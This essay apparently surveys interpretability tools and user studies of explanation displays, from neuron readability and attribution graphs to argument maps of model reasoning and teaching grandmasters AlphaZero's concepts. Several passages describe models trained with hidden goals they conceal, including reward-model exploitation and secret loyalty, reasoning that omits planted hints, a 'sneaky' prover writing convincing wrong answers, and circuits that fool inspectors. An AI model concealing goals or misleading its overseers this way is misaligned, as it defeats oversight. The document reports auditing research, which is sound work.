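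The 90% figure depends on what counts as one job, as Cammarata acknowledges, and would be lower for someone who treated the Titanic and steam engines as separate topics. *Media Monitor* also reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch, and that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center wrote that people understand less than 0.01% of what happens inside the leading models. Hilton's claim is compatible with Cammarata's, since a person can know what every word in a book means without having read it.

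*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from Anthropic, gives a clearer reason why neurons looked so confusing by examining what a neuron adds to the model's calculation as well as what activates it. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active for both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and John, the author of the fourth Gospel. The two are otherwise unrelated, but in both cases the neuron makes "John" a more likely output. An automatic description of what activates the neuron doesn't mention John.

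Shone and Dunlap found that neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. To read what a neuron adds, they used the J-lens, which Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The J-lens converts activity in the middle of a model into words that the model is ready to use. It might miss contributions that don't correspond to any word, so the true share could be higher.

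Cammarata's colleagues Tigges, Kowal and others (2026) tested how many neurons matter at once in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. They switched off the weakest 92.2% of activations at each step in the specialized parts of one Qwen model, and its predictions became only 2.9% worse by the usual measure. They still found some neurons that were genuinely polysemantic.

*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a blog reply, extended the test to 23 models. With the same 2.9% limit, the smallest Gemma 3 model had to keep 37.9% of its neurons for each word and the largest 21.5%. The largest has about 35 times as many neurons in total, so it had to keep about twenty times as many. If each active neuron takes the same effort to read, the total effort grows with model size, but more slowly than the number of neurons.

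This is good evidence that neurons are much easier to read than most researchers believed. It is weaker evidence that superposition is rare, because a sparse autoencoder might still find concepts that no single neuron represents. Someone making a display mainly needs to know which unit gives a simpler and more accurate picture. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons gave descriptions as sparse as those from sparse autoencoders. They used neurons to trace how a model gets from a city to its state's capital. Graphs of neurons need no transcoder, so they avoid its errors, but someone still has to prune and group them.

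### Tools in use in late 2026

Most of these displays are now available in a web browser. Neuronpedia is a public site that hosts feature pages and attribution graphs. *circuit-tracer*, a free program, computes the graphs, lets people label them, and shows how the model's output changes when they change a feature's value. *CLT-Forge* (2026) is a simpler alternative for academic researchers who want to train their own transcoders. The published graphs mostly cover small open models, such as Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B, because outsiders can't inspect the internals of the leading commercial ones. Goodfire has published an atlas of neurons to accompany its November 2026 paper.

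Grouping features by hand is slow, so researchers have begun to automate it. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) describes one method, and *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) uses language models to group and label the nodes. The second method produced useful labels on 15 existing graphs from one model. But it does not use information about where each feature sits in the network or which features feed into which, so it could group features that have similar labels but do different things. Automation also requires the viewer to trust the output of another model.

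The J-lens produces a list of words instead of a graph. It measures how small changes in a layer's activity affect later activity, averages this over many positions in text, and uses the average to turn the layer's activity into words. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, improved it by sorting the activity into clusters and mostly discarding those that gave poor results. Neuronpedia has a demonstration of the new version. A list of words is quicker to read than a graph, but it doesn't show how one concept led to another.

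Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim mainly to break models down completely into interpretable parts. It now puts more effort into work that could help with safety within about 18 months, such as finding out why a model misbehaved, according to Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026). One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who read only what a model writes may miss more of what led to its answer.

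## Tests of whether displays of neural-network internals help people

A display of a network's internals may make people feel informed, help them predict what the network will do, or help them find a fault in it. Someone can feel informed without gaining either ability, so researchers have to test each outcome separately. They have mostly tested prediction, and mostly on networks that classify photos.

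### Choosing between two photos

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) tested whether feature visualizations help people predict activity inside InceptionV1. Each question was about one unit, a group of neurons that respond to the same pattern in different parts of a photo. Participants saw nine images that activate the unit strongly and nine that activate it least. They then picked which of two new photos activates it more, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

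The ten people in the first experiment were right 82% of the time with synthetic images and 92% with real photos, which the researchers had included only as a baseline. They were also faster and more confident with the photos. The 23 people in a second experiment also did better with photos, and those who already knew about neural networks did no better than those who didn't. Both samples were small.

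Synthetic images have improved since then. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports a test in which 174 participants chose the right photo more often with a newer method, called MACO, than with the older one. The test compared only the two kinds of synthetic image, so it doesn't show whether MACO's images help people more than real photos do.

Bigger networks were no easier for people to interpret. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, gave the same kind of task to more than 1,900 online workers, covering 767 units in nine networks. The largest network had about 13 times as many parameters as InceptionV1, and some had learned from 400 million images instead of one million. With real photos, people got about 80% right for every network.

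Even 80% overstates people's understanding, because they were choosing between the two most extreme photos in the collection. When Zimmermann and colleagues used slightly less extreme photos for two of the networks, accuracy dropped sharply, and with synthetic images it fell close to chance. So people who could recognize the photos that activate a unit most strongly knew much less about how it responds to other photos.

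Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, found another problem with the task. They replaced the strongly activating examples with photos from the middle of the ranking, which give almost no information about the unit. Participants' accuracy should have dropped to 50%, but it was 60.0% for one network and 53.6% for another. Participants could still see the weakly activating examples, so they could sometimes rule out the wrong photo without knowing what the unit responds to. This probably explains some of the success in the earlier studies.

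### Confidence and accuracy

The 2026 study therefore used a task that people could not solve by ruling out a wrong photo. Participants studied a feature from a sparse autoencoder using a synthetic image, nine photos and maps of where the feature was active in each photo. They then clicked on the spot in a new photo where they expected the feature to be active. A score of 50 means the feature's activity at that spot equaled its average across the photo, and 100 means the person clicked on the most active spot. In a separate task, people described a feature in words and rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

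The analysis covered 377 people and six networks. Two of the networks were trained on labelled photos, and the other four were foundation models, which developers train on broad data for use in many tasks.

| Network | Type | Location score | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | Labelled photos | 86.0 | 3.61 |
| ViT-S | Labelled photos | 80.3 | 3.43 |
| CLIP | Foundation model | 79.7 | 3.51 |
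| DINOv3 | Foundation model | 79.6 | 3.41 |
| SigLIP | Foundation model | 71.4 | 3.38 |
| DINOv2 | Foundation model | 71.0 | 3.68 |

People felt most confident about DINOv2, even though it had the lowest location score and their descriptions of its features agreed with each other less than for any other network. This is the clearest evidence so far that people's confidence is a poor guide to their accuracy. It also challenges some researchers' use of DINOv2 as an example of a network with readable features.

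Colin and colleagues found no significant relation between how readable a network was and how well it performed, though six networks are too few to rule one out. Features were much easier to understand when they were active in one small part of a photo. Designers could aim for such features, and DINOv3, whose training encourages them, scored well above DINOv2.

### Predicting the network's answer

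Knowing what activates one unit is not enough to predict what the whole network will do. In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) tested whether people could predict a network's answers after studying heatmaps, which colour the parts of a photo that most affected the answer. Participants studied 15 photos, five at a time, with heatmaps and the network's answers. After each set of five, they predicted the network's answers for seven new photos without heatmaps.

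The researchers recruited 1,150 people and analysed data from about 240 for each of three tasks. The table shows last-round accuracy for people who had studied without heatmaps and for those who had studied with one of six kinds.

| Task | No heatmaps | With heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Husky or wolf | 62.9% | 67.9–84.1% |
| Two families of leaves | 78.6% | 79.5–86.3% |
| Kit fox or red fox | 58.8% | 54.1–62.6% |

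Over all three rounds, three kinds of heatmap helped significantly with the dogs and three with the leaves, but none helped with the foxes. The husky network classified images by whether the background was snow or grass, a fault that is easy to see in a heatmap that highlights snow. Participants only had to copy the network's answers, though, not say what was wrong with it.

The network had got many of the fox photos wrong, which is when an explanation would be most useful. A heatmap might show that the ears mattered, but not whether their shape, size or colour did. In this earlier study, Colin and colleagues found that heatmaps helped less when the highlighted parts of the two classes looked alike. They also found that standard computer scores for how accurately a heatmap reflects the network did not predict whether it would help people.

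### Pictures and labels that mislead

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues showed in *Don't trust your eyes* (2023) that feature visualizations can be completely wrong about a network. They added a small circuit to InceptionV1 that detects whether the input is a real photo or a synthetic image. The circuit passes on the signal from a unit that responds to feathers if the input is a photo, and from a unit that responds to donuts if it is synthetic. A feature visualization of the circuit's output unit therefore shows donuts, although with real photos the unit responds only to feathers.

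Researchers could also make the pictures of what a network's units detect look like the Mona Lisa. Changing the pictures for the whole last layer reduced the network's accuracy only from 69.1% to 68.7%, so an inspector who tested the network on photos would hardly notice.

Someone would have to do this on purpose, perhaps to hide something from a regulator. But Geirhos and colleagues also found a problem in ordinary networks. If a synthetic cat picture shows what the network responds to in cats, it should activate much the same units as real cat photos. They found that networks process the synthetic images largely along different paths. This may partly explain why real photos helped people more.

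Real examples can mislead too. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues looked at the sentences that most activate neuron 221 in the last layer of BERT, an early language model. The sentences from a collection of Quora questions were about the meaning of songs, those from Wikipedia began with dates, and those from novels described people taking out things such as a business card or a walkie-talkie. A person who saw only one collection would have given the neuron a clear label, but the label would have depended on which collection they saw.

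Two annotators then looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences without knowing how a computer had picked each set. Both found a pattern for 80% of 25 neurons, 82% of 33 random mixtures of neurons, and 14% of 29 sets of randomly chosen sentences. Since random mixtures looked as meaningful as neurons, a shared concept in the sentences that activate a neuron most is weak evidence that the network uses the neuron for that concept.

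BERT groups similar sentences together, so the sentences furthest along almost any direction tend to have something in common. Bolukbasi and colleagues therefore recommend checking every label on several collections of text. A stronger check is to change the activations and see whether the output changes as the label implies, as Anthropic did when it turned "Austin" into "Sacramento". If a label only looked right, there would be no reason to expect the output to change that way.

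### Hours spent on attribution graphs

Attribution graphs are hard to test on many people because reading them takes training. The best figures come from their developers. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight for about a quarter of prompts. For those prompts, a trained person could sometimes spot the key mechanism in under ten minutes and usually had the overall picture within one to two hours, though checking it could take longer.

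Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that analysing a graph takes a few hours, even for prompts of only tens of words. If failed attempts take as long as successful ones, each satisfying graph requires about four to eight hours of work. The researchers also judged for themselves whether their own tool's results were satisfying, so the one-in-four figure mostly measures how often they felt informed.

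Some of the graphs led to correct predictions. In one case, Claude 3.5 Haiku had to work out the cosine of 23,423, which it can't do, and the user suggested a final answer. The graph indicated that the model was working backwards from the suggestion. If so, changing the suggestion should change the model's working, and it consistently did. When the problem needed the square root of 0.64, which the model can calculate, changing the suggestion made no difference to the result.

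The researchers had picked these problems with a good idea of what they would find. A case about poetry is more convincing because they changed their minds after seeing the graph. They had set out to show that Claude writes rhymes without planning, but the graph showed features for "rabbit" active before the model began the line that ended with it. When they suppressed those features, the model wrote a line ending in "habit" instead. However, they found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined.

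### What machine-written labels leave for people to do

Labelling and grouping the features in a graph by hand can take one to two hours. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* describes a program that does this for about five cents when the graph has been cut down to 40–80 features. For 1,000 such graphs, the program would cost about $50, while doing the work by hand would take about six months to a year full-time.

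The program's labels were good enough to identify the intermediate step, such as Texas, in 97 of 100 simple questions like the one about Dallas. On arithmetic, the labels were too coarse to show the structure researchers already knew was there.

Automation shifts people's work from writing labels to deciding which results to look at. The researchers had the program annotate 1,000 graphs of sentences from Wikipedia, and another language model picked ten for them to review. They found two interesting. In one, the model being studied completed "the highway begins to follow the North" with "Fork", and features for rivers were active although the text had not mentioned water. Reviewing ten graphs to find two interesting ones is a good use of a person's time, but the researchers reviewed none of the other 990, so they can't say how many of those were interesting.

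People also have to correct the labels. *BehaviorBox* (2025) used a language model to label groups of words because doing it by hand would have taken too long. The researchers then rewrote labels that were slightly wrong and discarded groups that made no sense. This kind of checking is impractical for a transcoder with 30 million features, because reading the labels at one minute each would take one person more than 200 years of full-time work.

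Researchers have also started to use language models as judges, and to check the judges against a few people. In *C²R* (2026), three people read examples of 30 features in the language model Gemma-2-2B, described each feature and predicted where it would be active. A language model did the same task, and its predictions matched theirs 97.3% of the time. A match rate this high is easy to reach if the right answer is usually "not active". The correlation between the people's scores and the model's was a more modest 0.74.

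*From Input to Output* (2026) had two people rate how plausible machine-written descriptions of 40 features were. One person agreed with the system's own verdicts on 38 features, and the other on 37. Plausibility is a weak test because several different labels can seem plausible for the same neuron. All three possible labels for BERT's neuron 221, for example, would have seemed plausible to someone looking at the matching sentences. These studies support using a machine in place of a human rater, but they are much too small to show how well people can use displays of a language model's internals to predict its behavior.

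### Searching for a hidden fault

In 2025, Anthropic examined a version of Claude that its researchers had given the hidden goal of exploiting biases in reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. The training texts described these biases, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes. When asked for the best ingredient to put in a soup, the model answered "Chocolate". It had also learned not to reveal the goal when asked.

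Lindsey and colleagues found a feature that represents the biases. It was active in all 100 short conversations they tried, but in only one of them after they removed the speaker labels. The model had also learned behaviors that its training never directly rewarded, such as following a poem with a rhyme about having written it. Suppressing this feature and several related ones cut the probability of that rhyme from about 48% to 12%.

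This is good evidence that the features affected the model's behaviour, but weaker evidence that the display would expose an unknown fault, since the researchers already knew the goal. They had also trained their transcoder on texts describing the biases, and an outside inspector might not have such texts. Lindsey and colleagues warn that their method is quite likely to miss computation that matters for safety, so finding nothing wrong would be only slightly reassuring.

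To measure what a display adds, researchers need to compare searches for many hidden faults with and without it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) did this with 56 versions of the language model Llama 3.3 70B. Each version had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country, and was trained not to confess it. An AI investigator questioned each version and then made ten guesses at its hidden behaviour. The search counted as a success if any guess was right.

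The investigator succeeded 35.5% of the time by chatting alone. The best additional tool raised this to 58.0% by having another language model write many different openings for the target to continue, without looking inside the target. Features from sparse autoencoders gave little benefit on any type of target.

Sheshadri and colleagues noticed that some tools turned up useful evidence without improving the success rate of the investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5. Sometimes the model hardly used the tool, sometimes it couldn't tell useful results from noise, and sometimes it had good evidence but didn't work out what it meant. People could fail in the same ways, but Haiku 4.5 is a fairly small model, and a team of experienced researchers might get more out of the same features.

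## Experiments on showing AI reasoning as text or as graphs

Most people who use a language model see its answer and a written explanation of that answer, called a rationale, but never its features or attribution graphs. Many models also write out steps before answering, which researchers call a chain of thought or a reasoning trace. Reading these takes no training, so researchers can test different displays of them on hundreds of people.

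Written reasoning can leave out what actually influenced the answer. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (Mehta, 2026) planted hints in questions and checked whether 11 models mentioned them. In over 9,000 cases, the models almost never mentioned the hints unprompted, although they acknowledged them when asked directly. Requiring the models to report hints worked, but they also reported hints that weren't there, and their accuracy fell. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) speculates that a chain of thought is only one of many possible accounts of a computation spread across the network.

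A rationale can still help people check an answer, because a valid argument supports its conclusion however the model found it. But the arrows in a graph of a rationale come from the text, while those in an attribution graph come from the network's activations.

### Turning a rationale into an argument map

An argument map puts each claim in a box and uses arrows to show which claims support or count against others. *Graphionale* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) used the language model GPT-5.4 to make such maps in two steps. The model first received a question and an answer, and listed the claims needed to get from the question to the answer. It had to put one claim in each box and use as few boxes as possible.

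Suppose that Ann went to the park either from 9 to 10 or from 10 to 11, and that someone saw her in the library from 9 to 10. The map would look roughly like this:

```
Library, 9 to 10 ──objection──→ Park, 9 to 10 ──objection──┐

├──→ Answer: 10 to 11
Free, 10 to 11 ──────────────────support───────────────────┘
```

The model then shortened each claim to a few keywords. Readers could hover over a box to see the full sentence, and open or close branches of the map.

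The researchers chose the answer that the model had to justify, so they could also ask for a rationale for a wrong answer. Two people checked 60 of these rationales. Half drew a wrong conclusion from valid evidence, 43% contained false or invented evidence, and 17% left out something essential. Rationales for right answers had almost none of these flaws, so a careful reader could have used the flaws to spot wrong answers.

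### The Graphionale experiment

The 204 participants worked online in four groups. Two groups got verbal problems, such as putting seven objects in order from a list of clues. The other two got visual puzzles and had to choose the missing panel in a grid of shapes. For each type of problem, one group saw rationales as graphs and the other saw them as text with headings and bullet points. The comparison of formats was unusually fair because the text came from the same map and contained the same claims.

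Each person solved five easy problems and ten hard ones. For each one, they answered, read the rationale and could then change their answer. Five of the 15 rationales, four of them on hard problems, argued for a wrong answer. The table shows the difference graphs made, in percentage points.

| Outcome | Hard verbal problems | Visual puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Followed a wrong rationale | −19.9 | No clear change |
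| Chose the right answer despite a wrong rationale | +18.2 | −23.3 |
| Rejected a right rationale | No clear change | +18.6 |
| Accepted a right rationale or rejected a wrong one | +5.7 (could be chance) | −16.5 |

On easy verbal problems, graphs gave no clear benefit. On visual puzzles, they did harm at both levels of difficulty.

Only four of the ten rationales were wrong, so the 20-point drop in following wrong rationales should by itself have improved decisions on hard verbal problems by about 8 points. Decisions improved by 5.7 points, which implies that people with graphs also rejected right rationales slightly more often. How useful such a graph is therefore depends on how often the model is wrong.

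For both verbal problems and visual puzzles, the format that served people worse got better ratings. On seven-point scales, people who used graphs for verbal problems were 0.76 points less satisfied than those who used text, and thought they had learned less. For visual puzzles, people who used graphs were 0.74 points more satisfied than those who used text, and found the rationales more helpful. Different people rated each format, so nobody chose between the two.

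*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports a similar result from a smaller experiment with visual puzzles. The 27 participants became more accurate when they saw an AI's answer. Seeing its explanation then made them more confident but no more accurate.

### Why the results might have reversed

Wang and colleagues draw on Larkin and Simon to argue that a diagram helps when it has the same structure as the problem. A verbal problem is a chain of inferences, and a map lets the reader trace the chain to the inference that fails. A visible mistake also makes the AI look unreliable, which explains the poor ratings. One participant said that "once it gets one thing wrong it's hard to follow the logic".

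In a visual puzzle, the evidence is in the picture. The map turns it into abstract claims about size or colour, which the reader has to match to the shapes. Participants who had the map asked for highlighting on the picture itself, but so did about a quarter of those who had text. The text also described the shapes in words, so turning pictures into claims can't fully explain why graphs did worse.

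People may have done worse with graphs partly because they rushed. On visual puzzles, they spent 28.2 seconds per problem with graphs and 36.7 with text. Wang and colleagues think the graphs gave people a feeling of understanding that replaced real checking. That would explain why they corrected fewer errors, but it doesn't explain as well why they rejected more of the right rationales. They may simply have found the shortened claims hard to follow.

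The benefit on verbal problems appeared mainly among people who said they enjoy effortful thinking, but this analysis was exploratory. The study tested only one style of graph, on puzzles with a single right answer. A graph drawn on top of the picture might work much better.

### Other ways to display the steps

The largest reported gains from an interactive display come from *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025). In the study, 125 university students checked AI-written solutions to grade-school maths problems. One group read plain text. The others used text with colours and step-by-step controls, a display resembling computer code, or a graph of the calculation.

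| Display | Judged correctly | Found the wrong step |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% |
| Interactive text | 80.6% | 79.3% |
| Interactive code | 82.5% | 80.1% |
| Interactive graph | 85.6% | 85.2% |

Nine of the ten solutions each student saw were wrong, so a student who called every solution wrong would have scored 90%, better than any group. Finding the wrong step is more convincing evidence because it takes more than calling every solution wrong. The differences in accuracy between the three interactive displays could be due to chance, so much of the benefit may come from colours, summaries and seeing one step at a time, rather than from the graph. The paper also reports identical test statistics for accuracy, finding the wrong step and time, and at least two of the three are almost certainly mistakes.

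*ReTrace* (Felder, Miller and colleagues, 2025) tested displays of much longer reasoning traces. A second language model divided each trace into phases, such as defining the problem and checking the answer, and summarized them. Eighteen people each used a timeline, a set of expandable blocks and the raw text, with a different problem for each format. Their summaries of the reasoning model's strategy scored a median of 1.5 out of 2 with either the timeline or the blocks, and 1.0 with the raw text.

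The displays did not help participants judge whether the answer was right. Of the 18 participants, 17 judged correctly with raw text, 17 with the blocks and 16 with the timeline, though 17 preferred one of the new displays. The problems were too easy to show a benefit, since one only required adding 48 and half of 48. *ReTrace* provides better evidence that a display can help people describe a model's reasoning than that it can help them check it.

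Some studies measured speed or opinion instead. In *HoT* (2025), 63 students checked answers whose reasoning had highlighted facts, taking about 47 seconds per answer, compared with 62 without highlights. *Human-AI Chain-of-Thought, a collaborative workspace for sensemaking, visualization, steering, validation, and trust* (2026) notes that such highlights can also make wrong answers more persuasive. *Interactive Reasoning* (2025) let 16 people edit a tree of the model's reasoning about everyday dilemmas. They rated the tree 6.44 out of 7 for making sense of the reasoning, compared with 5.19 for ordinary text, but their accuracy could not be scored because the dilemmas have no answer key.

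### Errors that leave no mark

Some errors are much harder to notice than others, however the reasoning is displayed. In *Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025), 800 people each saw one rationale for a moral judgement about a picture and a short text. People reported an error in 69% of rationales that contradicted themselves and 66% of those with invented details, but only 39% of those that left out an important step. They also reported errors in 15.5% of sound rationales. Confident wording, such as "without doubt", made them notice fewer errors.

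Park and colleagues did not test argument maps. A map might not help readers notice omissions, because it has no box for a missing claim. A reader could notice that a conclusion has too little support only if they knew what support it needs.

### Training models to write solutions people can check

All these displays start with whatever the model has written. Another approach is to train the model to write something easier to check. This might be necessary because, in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024), the solutions of a model trained only to get grade-school maths problems right became longer and eventually almost unintelligible. People who had 45 seconds to check each solution became slower and less accurate.

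Their remedy was a game between a large model, the prover, and a much smaller one, the verifier:

1. The verifier learns to predict which solutions are correct.
2. The prover learns two roles. In the helpful role, it earns rewards for correct solutions that convince the verifier. In the sneaky role, it earns them for wrong solutions that do.
3. The researchers add the new solutions to the verifier's training data and repeat the process.

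Ideally, after training, the verifier accepts every solution from the helpful prover and rejects every wrong solution that a similar model could write. People took no part in the training, but by the end they could check the helpful prover's solutions about as well as those of the original model, which was much worse at maths.

The model trained to be checkable solved about 60% of the problems, compared with about 80% for the one trained only to be right, a drop researchers call a legibility tax. Training worked with a verifier about a thousandth the size of the prover, measured by computing power, but became unstable at a ten-thousandth. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a verifier can be too weak to check the work at all. If the same is true of people, this method would stop helping once the gap in ability between them and the model became large enough.

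Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, avoided the loss of accuracy by dividing the job between two models. A solver finds the answer, and a translator rewrites the solution so that a small verifier can check it. The solver got 57.0% of test problems right, and the translated solutions were right on 56.9%. Their version of the older method scored 22.3%, though they acknowledge that this may be partly because it had no room to reason before writing its solution.

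Kim and Lee report only that the solutions generally became shorter and better structured, and they did not test the translations on people. A translation also doesn't have to follow the solver's route, so it can help someone check the answer without showing how the solver found it.

Asking a model for an argument map seems to reduce its accuracy less than the original training game did. *Glassbox* (2026) compared four kinds of map with ordinary written reasoning. On one test, the language model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 90.0% without a map and between 86.5% and 91.4% with one. The largest drops were about 5 points, on another test. No one has yet tested whether these maps help people find errors.

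### Problems the reader can't solve

People could easily do most of these tasks themselves. A student checking grade-school arithmetic can redo every step, so a display only has to make errors easier to find. The results therefore provide little evidence about whether displays help with reasoning that the reader could not follow even with unlimited time.

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) came closer by using problems too hard for its participants. In the study, 125 high-school graduates each judged eight AI answers, half of them wrong, to maths, physics and chemistry problems from a highly competitive engineering entrance exam. The last column shows how often they said the explanation helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer.

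| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Found it helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | |
| Full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 56.5% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 64.0% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 83.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 72.4% |

People found the one-sided argument most helpful, although a different model had written it afterwards. They also accepted wrong answers most often when they saw it, so here too their opinions did not match their performance.

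Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning traces persuade people whether or not the answer is right, but in their data people accepted wrong answers equally often with and without a trace. Their recommendation to show arguments for and against an answer is sensible, but each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so the drop in acceptance from 54% to 47% could easily be due to chance.

On problems that participants said they could not solve, they correctly judged 46.7% of answers without an explanation and between 51.2% and 58.9% with one. Guessing would have given 50%. A good physics or maths teacher could have checked these answers, so even this experiment doesn't show what happens when no human expert can follow the reasoning.

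## Attempts to teach people concepts learned by machines

Chess and Go programs have outplayed the best humans for years, so researchers can use these games to study whether people can learn from machines that surpass them. Both games have clear rules, long written records and a reliable way to tell who is better.

A game-playing program may use ideas that people have no word for. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* reports that AlphaGo put the chance of a human choosing its move 37 in the second game at 1 in 10,000. If a move like this comes from a general idea, people might be able to teach the idea with a new word, a symbol or a set of examples. English-speaking Go players already use the Japanese word *tenuki* for leaving a local fight to play elsewhere. A teacher can use the word to point out an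 option that a beginner may not have considered.

### Looking for new concepts in AlphaZero

*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) tried to teach people new chess ideas through examples. AlphaZero learned chess by playing itself, without using human games, but *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* found many ideas familiar to human players in its activations.

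Ideas unknown to people seem more likely to be found in a network's deeper layers. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) found that the early layers of another strong chess network encoded human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy, while its deeper layers did so with only 50–65%. But the deeper layers could also be storing familiar concepts in an unfamiliar way that makes them harder to detect.

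Schut and colleagues treated a concept as a direction in the network's activations, meaning a particular weighted mix of neurons. They had no list of concepts to look for, so they relied on AlphaZero's own preferences:

1. They chose positions where two versions of AlphaZero, one slightly stronger, preferred different moves. An idea that matters there is probably one that AlphaZero learned late.
2. AlphaZero explores many continuations before it moves. They recorded its activations along the continuation it preferred and along worse ones.
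3. They searched for the simplest set of weights v that scores the preferred continuation at least as high at every step:

minimize Σ|vᵢ| such that v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every step t

Here z⁺ₜ and z⁻ₜ are the activations after t moves of the preferred and the worse continuation. The dot means multiplying each activation by its weight and adding the results. Suppose there were only two neurons, with activations of 0.9 and 0.4 on the preferred continuation and 0.2 and 0.4 on the worse one. The second neuron can't tell them apart, so its weight would be zero. (Something also has to stop all the weights from being zero, which would satisfy the inequality trivially.)

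Most directions found this way are not worth teaching, so Schut and colleagues applied two filters. To test whether a concept was teachable, they first looked for an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the finished version in fewer than 20% of the positions illustrating the concept. This removed 97.6% of the candidates. They then trained the earlier version on some of those positions and tested it on others. It improved much more than it did after training on random positions from AlphaZero's games.

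To test for novelty, they tried to rebuild each concept from directions common in AlphaZero's games, and then from directions common in human games. They kept the concept only if the directions from AlphaZero's games always gave the better reconstruction, which removed another 27.1%. Out of 1,000 candidates, fewer than 20 would pass both filters. The novelty filter finds ideas that are rare in human games, but players might know some of these ideas and seldom get the chance to use them.

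### Teaching four grandmasters

The pupils were four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each worked on three or four concepts, with different concepts for each player. They first solved four puzzles per concept, then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations, and finally solved new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody told them which puzzles shared a concept. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

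| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

All four players improved, but almost half of the total gain came from the first. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. The paper gives a standard error of 0.12, but the counts it reports imply at least 0.3, so the result is less certain than it looks. Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept.

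A bigger problem is the lack of a control group for the grandmasters. The researchers did have a comparison for the earlier version of AlphaZero, which they also trained on random positions. Schut and colleagues raise the possibility that seeing a dozen surprising solutions simply taught the grandmasters to look for surprising moves. They think such experienced players are less susceptible to this, which is plausible but untested. A second group of grandmasters could have studied random positions from AlphaZero's games and then taken the same final test.

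### Could the players say what they had learned?

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a sensible central square. AlphaZero first moved it further forward, provoking a pawn to advance and attack it, and only then retreated to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The apparently wasted move weakens the black king's defences by drawing the pawn forward, which later lets White give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still come out ahead. The same sacrifice would lose if the pawn had not advanced.

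In another puzzle for the same concept, AlphaZero made a quiet queen move that prepared a pawn sacrifice in front of its own king. A grandmaster explained the move well, noting that the queen stopped an enemy knight, protected a pawn and would be better placed for the sacrifice. The player who studied this concept solved none of four puzzles beforehand and two of four afterwards.

It is much less clear what the two puzzles have in common. Schut and colleagues wrote the descriptions of the concepts and warned that their wording might not fully capture them. The grandmasters called the ideas "clever" and "not natural", but these comments don't explain the principle behind the moves.

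Of the four tests of understanding, the evidence is strongest for using and predicting, since the players found more of AlphaZero's moves in positions they had not seen. The evidence for explaining is mixed, because players could explain particular moves but nobody stated the general idea. The study did not test checking. It scored the players on agreement with AlphaZero, so it can't show whether they would have noticed an AlphaZero mistake.

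### Go players before and after AlphaGo

Go provides far more data, though nobody assigned players to study with a program. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, analysed over 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. They used KataGo, a superhuman program, to score each move:

quality = 100% − (chance of winning after KataGo's move − chance of winning after the player's move)

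If KataGo's move would give a 55% chance of winning and the player's move gives 52%, the player's move scores 97%. The average quality of players' moves changed little for 66 years and then rose sharply after 2016.

Players also departed from previously recorded sequences of moves earlier in the game. Shin and colleagues identified the first move in each game that produced a new sequence. After superhuman programs appeared, these moves improved by about 1.1 percentage points and other moves by about 0.6. Shin and colleagues suggest that the programs encouraged players to explore, which may have improved their decisions.

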